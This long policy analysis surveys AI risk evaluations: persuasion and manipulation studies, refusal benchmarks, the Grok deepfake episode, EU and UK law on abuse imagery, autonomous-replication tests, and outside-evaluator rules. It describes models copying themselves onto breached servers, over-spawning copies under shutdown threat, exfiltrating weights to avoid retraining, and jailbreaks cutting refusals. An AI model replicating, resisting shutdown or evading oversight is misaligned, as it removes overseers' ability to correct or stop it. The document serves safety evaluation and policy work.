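*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained a month later.

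Models persuaded people most when they offered facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that kind of targeting most.

The more persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

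The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Another kind of training made models more accurate without a detectable change in persuasiveness. A developer could therefore probably improve a model's accuracy without making it much less persuasive, and a good score on a factual test is weak evidence of whether the model could sway an election.

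### Persuasion and manipulation

Google DeepMind researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt. A model that changes someone's mind with good evidence has persuaded them without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on questions of public policy, investment and health.

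A third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The rest talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. Researchers then measured changes in belief and asked participants to back their choice, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, and 8.8% otherwise. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour on policy, and both generally did better than the cards. On investment, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. On health, the version told not to deceive was worse at this than the cards. Results in India differed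 significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Counting manipulative phrases in a model's replies would cost developers much less than recruiting ten thousand people, but these results suggest that the count is a poor guide to how many people the model would sway. The count still has some value because manipulating people is disrespectful even when it fails. The experiment is also limited because its measure of success includes people whom the model convinced with fair arguments.

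### From opinions to actions

Most persuasion experiments measure what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

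The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The study therefore doesn't prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated, but it does show that a developer shouldn't assume a test of one covers the other.

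Models also out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models' advantage came from volume, as they wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models held to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had received coaching.

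All of these participants had agreed to a conversation, and most were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

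Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imagined referendum, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason is that people rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot. Only 60% of the target group saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on those it reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so most of the gap exists because passing remarks have a weaker effect.

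Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their study is the best evidence so far on everyday use, but it covers one issue and one cautious strategy. The estimated shift of 1 percentage point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, and a real shift of 3 points would decide many elections. The study also doesn't test a campaign that uses models to message voters directly.

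### Whether manipulation is a severe risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the EU's Code treat this danger in opposite ways. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked in the framework, which sets out its risk tiers. Three months later, the Code made it mandatory for signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to do this assessment for the EU whatever its own framework covers.

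OpenAI reserves its framework for dangers that could cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or irreversible, and the danger must be measurable. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because opinions change gradually and opponents can respond. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

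The EU bases its case on the AI Act's broader idea of harm, which includes damage to democratic processes and to society as a whole. A manipulated election could therefore qualify even if nobody died, and it would be hard to undo because a country can't easily rerun an election when the manipulation comes to light months later. Google DeepMind takes a position closer to the EU's and reported manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro under its own safety framework.

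The experiments give each side some support. Models can beat champion debaters, so it is hard to call their persuasive ability trivial. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This finding weakens the EU's case, because the Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the most capable models. It also weakens OpenAI's, because a ban on political campaigning can't stop someone who runs a small model at home.

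Usage rules also don't protect users from the developer itself. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly because the insertions were so clumsy. A company that wanted to influence its users more subtly would be unlikely to enforce its own rules against itself, but an assessment that a regulator can inspect offers at least some check.

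The Code seems right to require an assessment, but the evidence doesn't yet justify withholding a model because it is persuasive. The most useful part of the assessment would be an estimate of how many people would have a persuasive conversation with the model, since laboratory and everyday results differ on this point.

### Fraud and harassment

Refusal tests work for fraud and harassment much as they do for weapons. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives models simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks in categories that include fraud and harassment. It scores whether the model refuses and also how much of the task it completes. GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%, and Mistral Large 2 almost none. A simple jailbreak reduced the first two models' refusal rates to below 20%. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the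 method is now more useful than the scores.

Counting how often a model refuses to write scams doesn't measure how well those scams would work. Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 by sending phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, to 101 volunteers. Emails that AI researched and wrote automatically got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. AI would therefore raise the click rate by 42 percentage points for a criminal who would otherwise send generic emails. For one who already employs experts, the only gain would be a much lower cost.

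Harassment is harder to score because a message that seems harmless on its own may be frightening when a stranger sends it fifty times, and a tester who judges one request at a time will miss this. After release, developers can catch some of it by watching for repeated requests about the same person.

### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok, which xAI had built into X, posted many of the results publicly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X in January, citing "deeply concerning reports". Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European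 Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

X restricted the feature that month and promised to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on the platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies generally that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An October update from Ofcom (2026) covered the Grok investigation and X's handling of hate and terrorist content.

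A simple test before release, asking Grok to undress photographs of consenting adults and counting how often it complied, would probably have revealed the problem with images of adults. Testing the model alone would not have shown how X made the harm worse by letting strangers make an image and publish it under the victim's own post in one step. The Code's safety chapter, which xAI had signed, did not require testing the model either alone or as deployed on X.

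### Why developers can't freely test for child abuse imagery

Developers can't run the same test for sexual images of children, because making such an image is a crime even when done to check a safeguard. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from this testing or at significant legal risk if they do it. The same problem affects tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore can't find out when their safeguards fail or confirm that a repair has worked. They can check whether a model refuses a written request while its image generator is disconnected, but that doesn't show what the generator would produce if the refusal failed.

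The amount of AI-generated abuse material is growing quickly. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks this material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives this as a 26,385% increase, which implies that the IWF identified only 13 in 2024. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

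The Act became law in April 2026 and includes a "technology testing defence", which lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised people from prosecution when they test whether a model can produce prohibited images. The UK government intends to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. When it proposed the power, it said it might attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees and make serious breaches a crime punishable by a fine.

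The Act doesn't authorise any testers by itself. Parliament has to approve the regulations, and ministers then have to choose who may test. The defence permits testing but doesn't require it. When the government announced the plan, some campaigners argued that more was needed, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force as of August 2026. The government says it targets offenders who modify models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers.

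### The EU ban

The EU has banned nudification apps instead of adding the images they produce to the mandatory list of systemic risks. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems of any size.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which bans companies from selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and a second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for failing to evaluate a frontier model.

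The ban also affects ordinary developers, because a general-purpose image generator could produce such images too. Before putting a system on the EU market, they must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). It is not yet settled which safeguards count as adequate, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

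Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudifier" sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent such tools from spreading.

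The ban gives developers a strong reason to test their safeguards. For images of adults, they can test with volunteers, since the prohibition depends on lack of consent. They cannot do this for images of children, and the British defence would protect testers only from prosecution under UK law. A company in California or Paris would need similar protection there before it could test its safeguards for images of children directly.

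## Autonomous-replication checks

A model that copied itself to other computers and kept the copies running would have no operator for a regulator to fine or block. Shutting down one copy would leave the others running, and the developer couldn't withdraw, retrain or monitor them. Developers rely on those measures when a released model proves more dangerous than it seemed in testing, so replication could make any other danger from the model harder to stop.

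Autonomous replication would make a model's other dangers harder to estimate. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, METR, 2023) argues that evaluators would have to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money to run more copies, improve the software around them or train more capable successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm.

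A person could also set such a model loose on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, treats this "AI worm" as a separate threat from a model that acts on its own initiative. An ordinary computer worm repeats whatever method its author wrote into it, while a model could look for a new way into each system. The model would need only the ability to replicate, not a motive of its own, because the person would supply the motive.

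### The four parts of replication

To replicate without help, a model would have to do four things:

- obtain money and computing power
- obtain its own weights
- install a working copy on another computer
- keep that copy running when money runs short, equipment fails or somebody tries to remove it

The difficulty of each part depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the second part takes such a model almost no effort. A closed model such as Claude normally has no access to its own weights and would have to get them out of its developer's protected systems. The developer's defences against theft therefore also protect against the model copying its own weights out.

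A model's size also affects how easily its copies could sustain themselves. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would have to earn about $24 to $48 a day to cover the rent, unless it used somebody else's computers without paying. The most capable models probably need much more hardware, which would make them more expensive to run and easier to notice.

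### METR's twelve tasks

In 2023, METR tested agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which it defined as the extent to which an agent can make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights and software on new systems, and change its approach when a strategy fails. METR left out stealing the weights so that the results would still be useful if somebody else had leaked or stolen them.

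Kinniment and colleagues built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a set of files. Harder ones included installing an open-source language model on a rented server, and getting a consenting student's login details with a deceptive email. The agents often failed to open online accounts on their own, so METR supplied the accounts for most tasks. For the email task, it also supplied a debit card. Staff intercepted the emails and simulated the student's replies.

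Nine of the 48 runs fully succeeded, all on four easy tasks: finding the password, making a phone call, listing news headlines and looking up an election figure. On the other tasks, agents invented results or repeated commands that had already failed. One agent had to make sure its own software would restart after a crash. It issued a command that would have shut that software down if METR had not replaced it with a stand-in.

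METR had chosen tasks that were easier than replication, so failure is more informative than success. An agent that can't install a model on a server when it already has an account can hardly maintain a network of its own copies, but one that can install it might still fail at everything METR left out. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these four agents were far from able to replicate, but that the results gave little assurance about the next generation. They had already seen ability grow without a new model, since the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed more tasks than an earlier version.

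### RepliBench

AISI published a larger test, RepliBench, in April 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks spread across the four parts of replication. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. That threshold is low, because a model needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to have even odds of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

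UK AISI has since reported progress on 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. In December 2025, AISI judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to complete every part in sequence without anyone noticing.

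### Combining the parts

Suppose that a model succeeds 90% of the time at obtaining money and computing power, 80% at obtaining its weights, 50% at installing a copy and 50% at keeping it running. If the parts are independent, its chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18.

The four parts may well not be independent. Suppose the model can install and maintain a copy on a familiar type of computer but can do neither on an unfamiliar one, and half of computers are familiar. The last two parts then succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing all four doubles to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Dependence can also lower the chance. A model might pass the first part by renting the cheapest computers available, which are then too weak to run a copy. The four scores alone are consistent with any true chance from 0 to 0.5, the lowest score. Testers can avoid this problem by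 measuring each part only in runs that have completed the earlier ones, but that requires a test of the whole sequence.

Testing each step of replication separately can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers set up each one afresh. In a real attempt, the model would have to deal with the results of its earlier steps, including mistakes such as losing a password or configuring a computer badly.

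They can also make it look less dangerous, because a real attempt need not end at the first failure. With two independent tries at each part, the chance rises from 0.18 to

0.99 × 0.96 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

With ten tries at the whole sequence, the chance of at least one success is 86%. A model may also be able to skip part of the sequence. If its weights are already public, the 0.8 no longer applies, and the chance that a single attempt succeeds rises to about 23%.

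One lasting copy is a much smaller problem than a growing population, and growth depends on how many times each copy tries to replicate before somebody shuts it down. If 18% of attempts succeed, a copy that makes five attempts leaves 0.9 successors on average, so the population tends to die out. With six attempts it leaves 1.08, and the population can grow for as long as it finds suitable computers. A small improvement in avoiding shutdown could therefore matter more than a large improvement in earning money.

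### The Fudan claim

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole replication sequence instead of its separate parts. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), reported that 11 of 32 open-weight models had replicated themselves, although parts of it give the number as nine. Each model had ten trials. The best, versions of Mistral Large and Qwen2.5, succeeded in seven. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in three. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found little ability to self-replicate in their own, generally stronger models, but Pan and colleagues suspected that those companies had not brought out their models' full ability.

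The result depends on what the models received. The researchers prompted each model to replicate itself and included in the prompt a passkey for a service that assigned it a second container, a sealed-off virtual machine on the same physical server. The model could read a folder containing its weights and the scripts for starting it. The researchers gave it no procedure and left some necessary software off the installation list, so it had to work out what was missing. A trial succeeded if the new copy was running in the second container and answered a greeting.

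The Fudan test mainly covers one of the four parts, installing a copy. The models didn't have to earn anything, get past security to reach their weights, or survive an attempt at removal.

Critics can fairly object that copying files already within reach is the easy part of replication. Pan and colleagues reply that the copy must also run by itself and do everything the original can, including replicate. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, makes a similar distinction: it counts a local file copy as self-replication but treats copying to a neighbouring machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk. The Fudan models barely achieved the harder of these, because both containers were on the same server.

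AISI's results also suggest that installation isn't easy, since it was one of the parts the strongest models struggled with. The ready-made scripts probably explain much of the difference between AISI's results and the Fudan study's. The Fudan study shows that in early 2025 some fairly small models could install a working copy of themselves on a computer they had been given. It doesn't show that they could have escaped anyone's control, because the paper's definition requires replication only onto "a target device which it has access to".

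In further trials, Pan and colleagues added obstacles to the second container. The model installed missing software, stopped programs that were in its way and deleted existing files to make room. These trials show that a model may damage a system merely because it needs space, but they do not show how often this would happen.

### Tests that include a break-in

In May 2026, Palisade Research removed one of these forms of help by no longer giving the agent a login for the second computer, so the agent had to break in first. Palisade still told the agent which server to attack. The server had one deliberate weakness, no active defences, login details that an intruder could find, and chips powerful enough to run the copy.

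Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install a copy of a Qwen model. Those runs test whether a model can spread another model, not itself. The Qwen models that Palisade tested did copy themselves.

| Model | Broke in | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
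| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

A test that measured only break-ins would have rated the three Claude models roughly equal, but their rates of producing a working copy ranged from 6% to 81%. Copying was the hard part for Claude Opus 4, contrary to the objection to the Fudan study. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4.

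These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in 15% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in four of its 40 runs, and its overall rate was 73%. The rates that include refusals are closer to what a person would get by simply asking.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three successive servers in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes. One completed chain shows that this is possible but not how likely it is. In separate runs, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At those rates, with one attempt at each target, it would complete all three in about one run in a thousand.

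Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known methods than about models escaping human control. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real servers are better defended. They suspect the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, but they didn't test this. The first two conditions may already be less of an obstacle than in May, given the Astra models' later results on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy. Suitable chips are still rare among servers on the internet.

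A copy may not need to leave its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. This fits AISI's finding that models were weaker at keeping copies running than at the earlier parts of replication. A developer therefore can't fully assess the risk of autonomous replication by testing only whether its model can break into other people's servers.

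### Ability and inclination

Most of these studies instructed the model to replicate, so they measure what it can do when asked. METR also overrode refusals. When an agent wrote that it couldn't complete a task, staff replaced the sentence with one promising to make a plan, and the agent usually carried on. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it removes any evidence about whether the model is inclined to replicate.

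Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure inclination in 21 models. Each model ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and had permission to manage the cluster. In one scenario, it had to keep the service healthy as demand rose. In the other, an automatic process was shutting down copies of the service, and the model had to keep it available. Nobody mentioned replication. The main measure was

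overuse rate = trials with more copies than the task needed ÷ all trials.

In the first scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both made copies in all ten trials, but only Qwen made too many, which it did every time. When the service was under threat, Claude made too many copies in nine of ten trials and Qwen in none. Whether a model made too many copies in one situation was evidently a poor guide to whether it would in another.

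The excess copies less clearly show a wish to survive. Ordinary cloud software starts extra copies of a service when demand rises, and the second scenario's instructions required "uninterrupted service availability". All the copies stayed inside a cluster that the agents were allowed to manage. In four of its ten trials under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 set up a separate service that the shutdowns could not affect. The researchers call this an escape, but it was also the only outcome they counted as completing the task.

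In a follow-up in the first scenario, the instructions prohibited the agents from using the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies. OpenAI's o4-mini had made copies in nine of ten trials and now made them in two. When the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown, it made them in three. Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that self-preservation can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be due to chance. The stronger finding is that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial despite the ban, though never too many.

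The Fudan team also reported that a model copied itself to another machine without explicit instructions to do so, after reading that its owners were about to replace it with a new version. However, its instructions were to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade, which is close to an instruction to copy itself.

A 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, described by Air and colleagues, offers better evidence that a model's situation can affect its inclination. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The comparison isolates the effect of the threat of retraining, although the researchers created both the threat and the opportunity.

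As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests. The 2026 evaluation incidents, in which models entered other organisations' systems without permission, are a reason not to rely too heavily on that result. A model that crosses such a boundary to finish a task might also copy itself if a copy would help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) added a replication scenario in which models face persistent threats of termination.

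Developers need to measure both whether a model can replicate and whether it tries to, because the two results call for different protections. If a model can replicate but shows no inclination to, the main worry is that someone will direct it to, especially if the weights are public and that person can train away its refusals. If a model tries to replicate but fails, its developer has a warning and some time to act, since the next version may succeed.

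### Whether replication needs its own threshold

Developers gave replication less weight in their frameworks while models got better at it. Anthropic originally treated replication as a trigger for its stricter ASL-3 protections. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 policy reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those protections, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category in 2025, so it no longer delays a release. Both companies instead set thresholds for a model's ability to automate or speed up AI research.

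One reason for the change is that copies do harm only through their other abilities. A thousand copies of a model that can't do much are mostly a nuisance, but a model that could greatly speed up AI research might soon lead to more dangerous systems without ever leaving the company. The company's data centres also hold far more computing power than an escaped copy could easily obtain. Another reason is that a copy needs general skills to survive without help, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, and developers already measure these in other tests.

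METR, which introduced the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation, seems to accept part of this case. Its November 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Yet PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR gave a dedicated replication threshold lower priority than tests of adaptation and general autonomy. METR did so even though it thought authorities probably couldn't shut down well-hidden groups of agents.

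Those who want to keep the threshold stress that replication may be irreversible. Misbehaving agents can do only limited damage as long as people can easily catch them and switch them off, and replication could remove that limit. Replication may also be faster than detection. In Palisade's tests each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 estimate that Air and colleagues cite. If developers agreed to slow down, copies outside their control would not be bound by the agreement and might overtake them.

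A threshold for replication is also easier to explain than one for research ability. Pan and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers attempts at self-replication relatively easy to define and check for, and would forbid even failed attempts because they reveal unacceptable intent. His argument supports a ban on attempts more than a threshold for ability, since a model can be able to replicate without trying to.

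International texts from the Hiroshima Code to the Seoul ministers' statement have kept replication on their lists of risks, and the EU's Code includes it under loss of control. The European Commission also says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Governments may have kept replication on these lists partly because agreed wording is hard to reopen. A better reason to keep it is that they would have to deal with copies that no company controls.

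Replication is hard to defend as a separate condition for release now that a small, downloadable model can match GPT-5.4 on Palisade's test. Holding back one company's model would not keep the ability out of circulation. But a developer still needs to know whether it could shut its own model down, and a score for AI research doesn't measure that. General autonomy tests might be enough if someone showed that they predict replication. Until then, developers that have dropped the threshold should still test the whole sequence on each major model, because the success rate can change quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working copy in 16% of Palisade's runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, did so in 81%.

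## Outside evaluators and the regulator's own checks

METR, AISI, Palisade and Fudan University ran most of the replication tests, and none of them built the models they tested. For other dangers, much of the evidence before a release comes from the developer, which loses sales for every month of delay. Even honest staff can make a model look safer than it is, because they choose which tests to run and how long to spend trying to elicit a capability. They may also check an alarming score for mistakes more carefully than a reassuring one.

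Many companies also lack internal checks on this bias. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. Seven got zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their red lines.

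An outside evaluator with three days and an ordinary chatbot account will probably find less than the developer's own staff would. Rules on outside testing therefore have to cover access and time as well as independence.

### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

A company that has signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must have independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to running its own tests. The Code's glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. This doesn't prohibit fees. A consultancy that earns 2% of its income from the company would probably qualify and one that earns 60% probably wouldn't, but the Code doesn't specify a cutoff.

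Evaluators must know the relevant danger, have experience testing models, and have proper information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The company must give them the same resources as its own testers, including, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The guideline of at least 20 business days also applies to their work. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers unless the evaluators agree. Without that rule, the company could train the model on the test questions and spoil the test for later models.

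A company is exempt from outside testing before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer", or if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the same version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written reasoning of both where it exists. "Similarly safe" models are exempt from this requirement too. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not retaliate against them legally or technically, such as by suing them or closing their accounts, for testing the model or publishing their findings.

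According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the protection covers only evaluators who do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The Code's rule on testing before release, when a bad result would hurt the company most, doesn't repeat the ban on retaliation. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report may hire somebody else for the next model.

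### The "similarly safe" test, step by step

Suppose a company has assessed its largest model in full and wants to rely on that assessment for a smaller one. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so the smaller model could be exempt for weapons and not for cyber attack. The company has to do the following:

1. Choose a safe reference model. Either the model was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the report. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it.
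2. Look for new scenarios. The exemption fails if the company can reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
3. Compare scores on simple, up-to-date benchmarks. The new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant one, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
4. Check everything else it knows, such as differences in design, tools, tendencies and safeguards, for any reason to expect more risk.
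5. Leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

Benchmark noise makes the third step harder than it looks. Suppose both models score 60% on a test of 200 questions. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10 percentage points. The new model could be noticeably more capable and still get the same score. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 questions, although comparing the models question by question usually helps. Since the Code asks for a safety margin, this uncertainty should count against the exemption, and a company with a small test should want the new model to score clearly lower.

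A model that used the exemption to skip part of the assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one, because it hasn't completed the full process. A company therefore can't exempt a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, by comparing each with its predecessor. If a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

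The larger weakness is that the company applies the test itself. If it judges that a model is no more dangerous than an older one, it no longer needs an outsider to check that judgement. This seems too generous for cyber attack, where strong models get full marks on easy tests.

### What evaluators can miss with limited access

The Code calls for "adequate" access, including internal signals and other technical details "as appropriate", but does not specify what access a particular test requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time, then combines these into three levels.

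| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, including written reasoning and a version trained not to refuse | Also fine-tuning, the probability of each possible next word, and filter responses | Also full internal signals and custom training methods |
| Information | Instructions given to the model, its safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own results | Also the methods behind those results | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
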